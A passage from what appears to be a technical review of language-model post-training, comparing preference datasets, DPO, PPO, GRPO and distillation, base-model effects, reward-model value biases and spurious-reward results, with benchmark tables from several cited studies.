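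| Dataset | Pairs left after filtering | Mean score gap, chosen minus rejected | Mean length of chosen response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 4.98 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 6.65 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | 4.18 | 79 |

HelpSteer3 worked less well in training than these figures suggest, even though the reward model separates its responses best. Its prompts are varied and complex, and the reward model could not score the policy's new answers to them consistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. HH-RLHF has simpler prompts, and its much older, shorter answers don't matter here because the policy writes new ones. Even so, training on all 112,052 of its prompts damaged coding and instruction following, and the team used only the 75,815 left after removing those with missing, empty or broken responses.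 Prompts about tool use or strict constraints also failed, again because the reward model could not judge the answers.

The paper gives no scores for these trials, so the size of each effect is unknown. The trials still suggest that a prompt set has to suit the reward model, and an offline comparison of recorded responses may not show this.

A linear penalty lowers the score of an overlong answer if that score is positive and leaves negative scores unchanged. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of them would change which overlong answers the penalty affects. The rule may work well with this reward model but need adjusting for another.

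This last stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks the team tracked moved by at most 1.3 points. The gains are probably real, but the team monitored the reward model's score on Arena-Hard v2 prompts during the run. If that score helped decide which checkpoint to release, the benchmark was not a fully independent test. The paper reports no DPO run from the same checkpoint, so its results don't show whether reinforcement learning was the better choice.

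### How preference training lost its place as the final stage

In 2023, preference training was the last stage of the recipe. A year later, Tülu 3 added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after it, and in January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems the main stage. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, dates the decline of DPO in leading recipes to R1's release. Most developers moved preferences into the reward of a reinforcement learning stage, and he named Olmo 3 as the exception.

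The Olmo team kept DPO for practical reasons, describing it in the *Olmo 3* announcement as cheap, stable and easy to iterate on. They also tested whether it was still worth having by training a 7B reasoning model with and without each of the two stages after SFT, in all four combinations.

| Stages after SFT | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| RLVR | 71.9 |
| DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

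DPO added 2.2 points even when RLVR followed. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run. The RLVR runs lasted 1,000 steps, and longer runs might have closed some of the gap. The preference pairs in this test were reasoning traces from a strong and a weak Qwen3 model, so they trained the policy to solve problems at least as much as to match what users like.

Training stages also interact, which makes it hard to judge each one alone. Geng and Lambert recall an SFT checkpoint that scored below another but finished well ahead of it after both went through DPO. A team that picks the highest-scoring checkpoint after every stage can therefore end up with a worse assistant.

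Many of the 2026 recipes add distillation from several teachers. Lambert and Timbers trace this method to MiMo Flash v2 in January 2026, and by the summer DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were using more than ten teachers each. A developer first trains a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, usually with SFT and then reinforcement learning. A general student model then writes its own answers, and training lowers the divergence from the relevant specialist $\pi_T$:

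$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The difference between the student's and the teacher's log probabilities for a token is the same quantity as the KL penalty in PPO-style training, with the teacher in place of the reference model. If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 10%, the difference is 1.39 in natural logs, and training makes the token less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward model gives one score for the whole answer.

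*Motif 3* (2026) describes a simple version with seven specialists. The student writes one answer to each prompt, and training uses only the probability that the specialist for that prompt's domain gives to each token in the answer. This stage has no reward and no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so any preferences the student picks up here must come through a specialist.

Lambert and Timbers think the method spread because many goals mixed in one reinforcement learning run eventually compete, and because separate teams can build separate specialists. The second reason is more about organisation than learning. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert says the Allen Institute's recipe stayed simple partly because the institute could not add teams the way large companies do. So a recipe's popularity among large developers is weak evidence that it would suit a small one.

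Developers haven't settled on the new order of stages either. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) distils first and then runs reinforcement learning in which human-feedback rewards are one signal among several. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) begins with distillation, applies one pass of length-normalised DPO, and then alternates reinforcement learning with SFT. Its DPO stage is short, at 140 updates of 128 pairs, or about 18,000 pairs. Its beta of 5 applies to per-token averages, so for 300-token answers it is equivalent to a beta of about 0.017 in Zephyr's loss, which used 0.1. Direct losses are therefore still in use, though few of the largest developers rely on them.

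### What a ranking of released models can't separate

Zephyr 7B scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, 0.48 points higher than Llama 2 Chat 70B, which scored 6.86. The two assistants differ in training objective (DPO versus reinforcement learning), source of preferences (GPT-4 versus paid annotators), base model, size and SFT data. This comparison can't separate the effects of those five differences, although in 2023 the result looked like a win for DPO or for GPT-4's preferences.

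Another result in the comparison by Tunstall and colleagues suggests that the base model mattered. Mistral's own chat version of Mistral 7B, the base for Zephyr, scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, nearly matching Llama 2 Chat 70B without Zephyr's data or DPO stage. But Mistral's chat recipe differed from both of the others, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the base. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On the original AlpacaEval, Llama 2 Chat 70B scored slightly higher than Zephyr, with 92.7% against 90.6%.

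Rufus-Air and the vendor's GLM-4.5-Air assistant share a base model, so Rufus-Air's 29.8-point lead on Multi-challenge must come from the recipe. Scores that Chang and colleagues published between stages show that the instruction-following stage alone raised Multi-challenge from 31.1 to 55.8, so about two thirds of the lead was there before preference training began. The remaining 10 points came from three tool-use stages and the preference stage, but no one measured Multi-challenge between those stages, so their effects can't be separated.

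## Experiments that change the base model

The three assistants built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base show that one base can lead to very different results. To measure what the base contributes, researchers keep the data and objective the same and change the starting model. Most of these experiments compare only two or three small models. Any two models differ in pretraining data, size and tokenizer at once, so such a comparison can show that the base matters but seldom which property is responsible.

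### Three starting points called "the base"

Strictly, the base model is the pretrained model, but papers on preference losses often use "base" for a checkpoint that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training can also start from an instruct model, a finished assistant that its vendor has put through SFT and usually some preference training. An instruct model may already keep to the dough prompt's 80-word limit, and would then learn little from a preference pair about that limit.

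The survey by Liu and colleagues tests nine losses from two kinds of starting point. Its "base" runs start from SFT checkpoints trained on UltraChat, then train on UltraFeedback preference pairs. Its "instruct" runs start from the vendors' own chat models. The table gives averages over six benchmarks covering instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. R-DPO is DPO with a length penalty.

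| | Mistral 7B, SFT checkpoint | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, SFT checkpoint | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.4 | 34.9 | 31.9 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 38.2 |
| R-DPO | 26.0 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 38.5 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.0 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.0 | 34.8 | 37.3 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 37.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 27.5 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
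| RRHF | 25.2 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 38.7 |
| CPO | 26.4 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 32.6 | 34.5 | 37.3 |

With Llama, the ranking of the losses nearly reverses when training starts from the instruct model instead of the SFT checkpoint. The four best losses from the SFT checkpoint (SLiC-HF, KTO, SimPO and ORPO) are the four worst from the instruct model, and RRHF moves from last to first. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.87 for Llama and −0.14 for Mistral, where ORPO falls from first to last. Liu and colleagues write that ORPO has the highest average from both SFT checkpoints, but in their table SLiC-HF has a higher average on Llama.

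Whether preference training helps on these tests also depends on the starting model. Sixteen of the 18 runs from SFT checkpoints improved the average, but only one of the 18 runs from instruct models did, and by 0.1 points. Much of this difference comes from IFEval. ORPO raised the Mistral checkpoint's IFEval score from 3.4 to 28.4, which accounts for about two thirds of its gain in the average. It lowered the instruct model's score from 48.4 to 37.6.

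These results don't isolate the starting point, because the preference data changed with it. Liu and colleagues replaced the UltraFeedback responses with new ones from the starting model for the instruct runs. The vendors' earlier training also confounds the comparison. Llama 3 Instruct had already been through Meta's six rounds of SFT and DPO, so another DPO run was in effect a seventh round on different data. Outsiders can't check whether a vendor's data overlapped with UltraFeedback or included IFEval-style constraints. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues note in *Fixing It in Post* (2025) that most of the post-training datasets behind leading models remain inaccessible.

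A ranking of losses tested on an instruct model shows how well each loss works on top of one vendor's unknown recipe. This helps developers who plan to start from the same model, but it doesn't show which loss would work best when starting from a pretrained model.

### The same objectives on Llama and OLMo

Starting from pretrained models avoids the vendor's undisclosed post-training. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) applied SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO to pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using preferences from one domain and testing on another. The three shifts were from Reddit to news summaries, from engineering to cooking questions, and from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence. For the first two, GPT-5-nano compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset.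 For the third, a moderation tool measured the share of safe replies.

Karouzos and colleagues compared Llama and OLMo on summarizing Reddit posts and news. Before fine-tuning, Llama's summaries beat the reference 45.0% of the time on Reddit and 16.0% on news, while OLMo's did so 41.8% and 39.1% of the time. After SFT on news summaries followed by DPO on Reddit preferences, Llama's win rates rose to 67.8% on Reddit and 56.8% on news, and OLMo's rose to 91.0% and 60.4%. The gap between the domains shrank from 29 points to 11 for Llama but grew from 3 points to 31 for OLMo. A pretrained model that does about equally well in two domains can therefore lose that balance in preference training.

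The difference was larger in the safety test. Karouzos and colleagues used a stronger teacher model to write responses for the new domain, then treated these as chosen and the dataset's original responses as rejected. After SFT on the teacher's responses, OLMo gave safe replies to 99.8% of cybercrime prompts and 95.6% of violence prompts. Adding DPO on the teacher pairs cut these figures to 74.5% and 63.1%. Llama stayed above 99% and 95%, respectively, after the same steps, and KTO and ORPO did not cause such drops in OLMo. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can overwrite what SFT taught about safety, but they did not test why this happened only to OLMo.

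They also conclude that GRPO protects a model from over-specialising, because when Llama was trained only on Reddit data, the gap between its Reddit and news scores was 3.8 points with GRPO and 31.8 with DPO. But GRPO's gap was smaller because it did much worse on Reddit (62.6% against 89.9%), while the news scores were almost the same (58.8% against 58.1%).

The source of the data had a larger effect than the loss. Llama scored 83.4% on news after SFT on the teacher's news summaries and 36.1% after SFT on Reddit summaries. The quality of the teacher's writing was not the only reason, since DPO on teacher-written data led to 62.9% on news when the data came from Reddit and 78.5% when it came from news. A tenth of the teacher's data worked about as well as all of it.

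The drawback was that the summaries became more alike. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each text with the Llama models and scored how much they differed in meaning, where zero meant they were identical. The score fell from 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data to 0.24 after DPO on the same data, and to 0.07–0.08 when SFT, DPO, KTO or ORPO used the teacher's data. About 10% of the summaries from models trained on the teacher's data followed one template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human ones. The judge did not penalise this. The study tested diversity only on Llama, so we don't know whether OLMo would have become as uniform.

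### The same SFT data on two pretrained models

Djuhera and colleagues tested whether an SFT dataset that works on one base model also works on another, as developers who reuse public datasets assume. They trained both Llama-3.1-8B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B on three public mixtures: Tülu 3's SFT data, SmolTalk and Orca. Tülu 3's mixture is mostly single-turn and heavy on mathematics and code, while about 70% of SmolTalk's examples are multi-turn conversations.

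Djuhera and colleagues also built a fourth mixture, TuluTalk. They used Llama-3.3-70B to label the task and prompt quality of every Tülu and SmolTalk example and to rate whole multi-turn conversations. A reward model scored the single-turn answers. They kept the best examples, then relaxed the thresholds slightly for tasks that the filter had depleted. TuluTalk has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3's mixture and 27% fewer than SmolTalk.

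| SFT data | Llama-3.1-8B, average of 14 benchmarks | SmolLM2-1.7B, average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 31.1 |
| Orca | 47.7 | 32.4 |
| Tülu 3 | 50.3 | 35.2 |
| SmolTalk | 51.4 | 35.5 |
| TuluTalk | 51.6 | 35.9 |

The four mixtures rank in the same order on both models. The choice of model matters much more than the choice of mixture, since Llama leads by about 15 points on every mixture, while the best and worst mixtures differ by less than 4. Llama's lead was under 11 points before SFT, so it gained more from the same examples. Because Llama is nearly five times as large, the comparison is better evidence about the effect of size than about the effect of model family.

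Both models ranked the mixtures the same way, which is encouraging, but the ranking changed with the amount of data. In trials with about a tenth of the examples, SmolTalk beat the filtered mixture on both models, while with the full data TuluTalk won by 0.2 and 0.4 points. Margins this small could be noise.

Individual skills transferred between base models less reliably than the average score did. When Djuhera and colleagues added about 3,000 examples from depleted tasks to the filtered mixture in the small trials, IFEval scores rose by 3.3 points on SmolLM2 but fell by 0.4 on Llama.

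Finally, they applied DPO to the Llama models trained separately on Tülu 3's data, SmolTalk and TuluTalk, and the TuluTalk model still performed best. An advantage from SFT can therefore remain after preference training. They did not repeat the DPO stage on SmolLM2, so we don't know whether this holds for another base model.

### How a reward model's base affects its values

A PPO-style recipe involves a second choice of base model, the one from which the developer builds the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this choice affects which values the reward model scores highly.

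The method pairs a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with every token in the reward model's vocabulary, scores each pair and sorts the results. Because the search covers every possible one-token answer, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one, which sampling could miss. In earlier work, the top-scoring answers were variants of "Love" for a reward model based on Google's Gemma and variants of "Freedom" for one based on Llama, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

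To test the difference more broadly, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary from psychology that lists words for agency, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and words for communion, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). They ranked the dictionary's nouns with ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, under 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

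When the question asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma reward models did. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Communion words still outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both families, on average by 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama and 5 to 0 for Gemma.

The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing, so Llama reward models don't simply give agency words high scores in every context. In a second dictionary, of moral terms, words for care also reversed, but words for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same order whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. For those words, the difference between model families may have little to do with values.

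Comparing the ten public models does not isolate the effect of the base model. Three developers made eight of them, and three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the same data and settings. On the question about the greatest thing, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps and then stopped narrowing.

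That run used 77,000 preference pairs. In other runs, the source of the pairs made little difference, but it took about 100,000 pairs or more to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's. Its gap did not close with 106,000 pairs, and it seemed to widen in the 77,000-pair run. The figure of 100,000 therefore applies to one pair of models and one kind of value. A public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preference pairs, though their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

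All of the new reward models started from instruct models, so the bias could have come from the vendors' alignment training. To test this, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to the dictionary's nouns as answers. The same split appeared in both the instruct and pretrained versions. This is good evidence that the difference exists before alignment, although the vendors' training may have strengthened it.

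They also compared the instruct models through the identity behind DPO. For any two models, the log-ratio of their probabilities acts as the reward that would turn the first into the second. The raw ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p).$$

A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion under the first model to one in a billion under the second has a log-ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score near zero. A word that rises from 10% to 40% has a log-ratio of only 1.4 but a weighted score of 0.35. On the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons from Gemma 2 to Llama 3 models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap between the two words' scores mostly grew with size.

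These results are limited evidence about chat assistants because few requests have a one-word answer. The full search also leaves out words that a tokenizer splits into several pieces. The group's earlier work found similar patterns using an approximate search for answers of up to nine tokens, but these are still far shorter than a normal reply. A reward model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" might still score two pieces of career advice sensibly.

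Christian and colleagues also did not train a policy against these reward models, so the effect on an assistant's answers is unknown. A policy inherits biases from its own base model, and the KL penalty helps preserve them. Malik and colleagues' advice to build the reward model from the same model family as the policy could therefore reinforce biases that the two models share. Following it would make PPO training more reliable, but a reward model from a different family might offset some of the policy's biases.

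### The claim that alignment brings out what pretraining put there

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough for alignment, so *LIMA* used 1,000 examples with varied prompts and a uniform answering style. Later in 2023, URIAL went further and aligned models through examples in the prompt, without any further training.

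*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that simple methods achieve some alignment, not how much of alignment is superficial. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that a skill that appears after training was already latent. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" as vague and points out that some supporting arguments are based on the number of training examples, some on the number of parameters that training changes, and others on prompting alone. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

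Djuhera and colleagues' scores partly fit the hypothesis. SFT changed Llama's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU by at most about 2 points, but raised its IFEval score from 12 to about 74 with three of the four mixtures. SmolLM2's score on the coding test HumanEval went from 0.6% to at most 1.8%, which suggests that SFT could not supply a skill the base model lacked. However, its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 30% to 54% with TuluTalk, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

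The most striking evidence for elicitation came from reinforcement learning on mathematics rather than from chat training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right. The gains are in percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| Reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
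| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct answer format | 13.8 |

Qwen improved at mathematics when trained with meaningless rewards, including random ones, but the same rewards often failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Since random rewards carry no information about mathematics, Qwen must already have had the ability.

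*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token that already has a 90% probability can't rise by 20%, so the upper limit never stops an upward push, while the lower limit stops a downward push at 72%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This Qwen model tends to write out its reasoning as code, and its answers are more often correct when it does. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that use code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

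Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In its review of the debate, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark, and that random rewards barely helped the instruct version of the same Qwen model. It adds that an unsuitable prompt format makes the untuned model look weaker than it is, so some of the apparent gain comes from overcoming the bad format.

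Neither explanation covers all the later results. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that random rewards can also help models that have not seen the test. They reason that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) then improved OLMo 2 with random rewards, using newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Early pretraining checkpoints hardly improved even with correct rewards, and late ones improved only with correct rewards. Some runs also improved with random rewards once the checkpoint had entered mid-training, a last phase of pretraining on selected, task-focused data.

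Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of its training data more cleanly than most studies of base models. They trained two checkpoints, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Chen and colleagues' account is based on the quality of the answers, so it does not explain why the later model gained more from identical data.

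The averages are more informative here than the best runs that Mao and colleagues emphasise. In one of the 16 runs behind the 4.5-point average, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80%. But picking out that run requires knowing the correct answers, and random rewards are meant to contain no information about them.

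## Experiments that change where preferences and prompts come from

Preference datasets differ in who decides which response is better, in their prompts, and in the models that wrote the responses. The experiments in this section keep the starting model and the objective fixed and change the data. In the most thorough one, from 2024, the choice of dataset changed scores far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. But public datasets tend to differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them seldom shows which difference changed the scores.

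### Four sources of preferences

Paid annotators made HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the method, in which a crowdworker reads two model responses and picks the more helpful one. Workers judge harmlessness in a separate collection, for which they write prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues gathered new feedback and updated their models about once a week.

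NVIDIA's HelpSteer also relies on paid annotators, but they rate each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer* (2023) notes that this scales better than comparing responses in pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. But ratings miss some small differences. For a successor dataset, NVIDIA collected both ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating.

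Votes from Chatbot Arena cost less and cover whatever its visitors want to ask, but nobody trains the voters or gives them guidelines. Forum datasets such as SHP-2 and StackExchange are cheaper still. They pair two replies to the same post and treat the one with more upvotes as the chosen response. People wrote both replies, so they may be quite unlike anything a chat model would generate.

The fourth source is a model that acts as the judge. UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from late 2023, use GPT-4.

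### UltraFeedback step by step

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Twenty thousand came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and a similar number from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. Most of the rest came from two sets of synthetic instructions, and a few thousand were questions designed to elicit false answers.

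For each prompt, UltraFeedback drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. The pool included strong and weak members of the same model families, so that a family's writing style would not become a sign of quality. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle, such as a reminder to be truthful, to make the answers more varied.

GPT-4 then read all four answers together and graded each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given written criteria for every grade and had to give a reason. In a separate step, it critiqued each answer individually and gave it one overall score.

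Averaging the four grades, as Tülu 3's pipeline does, lets a high grade on one aspect make up for a low grade on another. Suppose a 95-word answer to the dough prompt gets 3 for instruction following and 5 for each of the other three aspects, while a 60-word answer gets 5 for instruction following and 4 for each of the others. The longer answer wins 4.5 to 4.25, even though it breaks the 80-word limit.

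To check GPT-4's labels, Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other 55–58% of the time. Ties counted as a third option, so guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 predicted a student's judgment about as well as another student did. The low agreement suggests that many of these pairs had no clear winner.

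### Fourteen training runs on one 13B model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model with DPO on 13 preference datasets, using UltraFeedback twice. The average score covers six categories made up of 11 benchmarks, three of which are shown separately.

| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
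| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
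| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k (mathematics) | Human | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Synthetic | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| *None (SFT model)* | | | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | Human | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
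| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Most datasets changed the average score by about a point or less, and factual knowledge barely changed in any run. Half of UltraFeedback's 4.2-point gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and another third came from instruction following. Ivison and colleagues had removed the TruthfulQA prompts from the training data, so the model was not trained on the test questions.

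The Arena votes did badly because of their safety scores. Without that category, the 2023 votes would have the fourth-best average of the 14 runs, behind Nectar and the two versions of UltraFeedback. They raised instruction following by 6.6 points, more than Nectar did, even though GPT-4 labelled Nectar and also judges two of the three instruction-following tests.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers prefer more toxic answers. They may, but voters who only dislike refusals would also lower the safety score, because it includes XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound similar. The prompts probably explain only part of the fall. Training on the UltraFeedback pairs whose prompts came from ChatGPT users reduced safety much less, to 87.5, though Arena visitors may ask for harmful content more often than those users. PPO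 on the 2023 votes cut safety half as much as DPO did, so the drop depends on the training objective as well as the votes.

### Dataset size, prompts and response quality

The datasets range from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, and because training makes three passes over the data, larger datasets also get more training. Ivison and colleagues repeated the runs for three of the larger datasets, using only as many pairs as UltraFeedback has.

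| Dataset | Average, full size | Average, 60,908 pairs | Truthfulness, full size | Truthfulness, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 59.2 | 58.4 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.1 | 57.8 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
| StackExchange | 57.8 | 56.7 | 67.4 | 56.2 |

UltraFeedback's lead grew, so the lead does not come from having more pairs than these datasets. StackExchange lost its entire gain in truthfulness, which suggests that forum votes can help, but only in very large numbers.

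Dataset size matters more in the comparison with HelpSteer, the best of the small human datasets. When Ivison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback subsets of about 10,000 pairs, average scores fell to between 57.3 and 58.6, a range that includes the 58.0 from HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs. Each subset covered only some of the prompts or some of the responding models, which may have lowered its score. Still, at this size GPT-4's labels show no clear advantage over paid annotators' ratings. Of the two AlpacaFarm datasets, which come from a single project, the GPT-4 version scored 0.7 points higher than the human one, but it has twice as many pairs.

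Within UltraFeedback, the source of the prompts affected the results. The 20,939 FLAN pairs gave the highest average score of any single prompt source (58.9) and the highest truthfulness score. Prompts from ChatGPT users were best for instruction following, and UltraChat's were best for reasoning. The subsets differ in size, but UltraChat's 9,929 pairs beat the 19,948 pairs from ChatGPT users by 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues conclude that a varied set of prompts is important.

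Using answers from stronger models made little difference. Training on subsets with answers from only the strongest, middle or weakest models in the pool gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. Ivison and colleagues infer that label quality matters more than answer quality. But GPT-4 labelled all three subsets, so the test shows only that answers from stronger models did not help.

Ivison and colleagues chose their training settings in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used them for every dataset, which may have put the other datasets at a disadvantage in the comparison.

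*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared five DPO datasets on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The best average on both models again came from a large, varied synthetic mixture, Tülu 3's preference data. Both models had already been fine-tuned on Tülu 3's SFT data, which shares prompts with the preference data, so this mixture may have had an advantage.

### Scoring by aspect

Ivison and colleagues recommend scoring each aspect separately and averaging the results. Their cleanest evidence is the pair of UltraFeedback runs, which used the same prompts and pool of responses and scored 61.0 with aspect scores and 60.3 with overall scores. The 0.7-point gap comes from single runs and could be noise. GPT-4 also saw all four answers side by side when it graded aspects but only one at a time when it gave overall scores, and this alone may have made the aspect grades more consistent.

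Cui and colleagues had the same problem when they trained reward models on the two kinds of score. Training on aspect scores gave 71.0% accuracy in predicting human preferences, compared with 69.9% for overall scores, and three quarters of the difference came from one of the four test sets.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one reward model to predict all five attributes that people rated in HelpSteer2 and another to predict helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench (93.0 against 92.4), so the comparison gives no evidence that scoring by aspect improves a reward model. Scoring by aspect may still be useful to a developer who wants to change how much each aspect counts later, for instance to give instruction following more weight.

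### Changing only the prompts in PPO

PPO lets an experimenter change the prompts while keeping the reward model and its preference data fixed. Ivison and colleagues first tried to improve scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics on which the SFT model scored 46%. The best run used a 70B reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, and reached 62%. A run with a 70B reward model and about 60,000 general UltraFeedback prompts reached 58%, so most of the gain did not require targeted prompts.

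Smaller reward models benefited less. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with either set of mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts, probably because it could not accurately score answers to unfamiliar questions. Chang and colleagues had the same problem when choosing prompts for Rufus-Air.

Next, Ivison and colleagues mixed 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts into the UltraFeedback prompts, keeping the total at 60,908. The overall average score fell slightly with all four reward models.

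| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts | Average, UltraFeedback prompts | Average, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback data | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixed data | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback data | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
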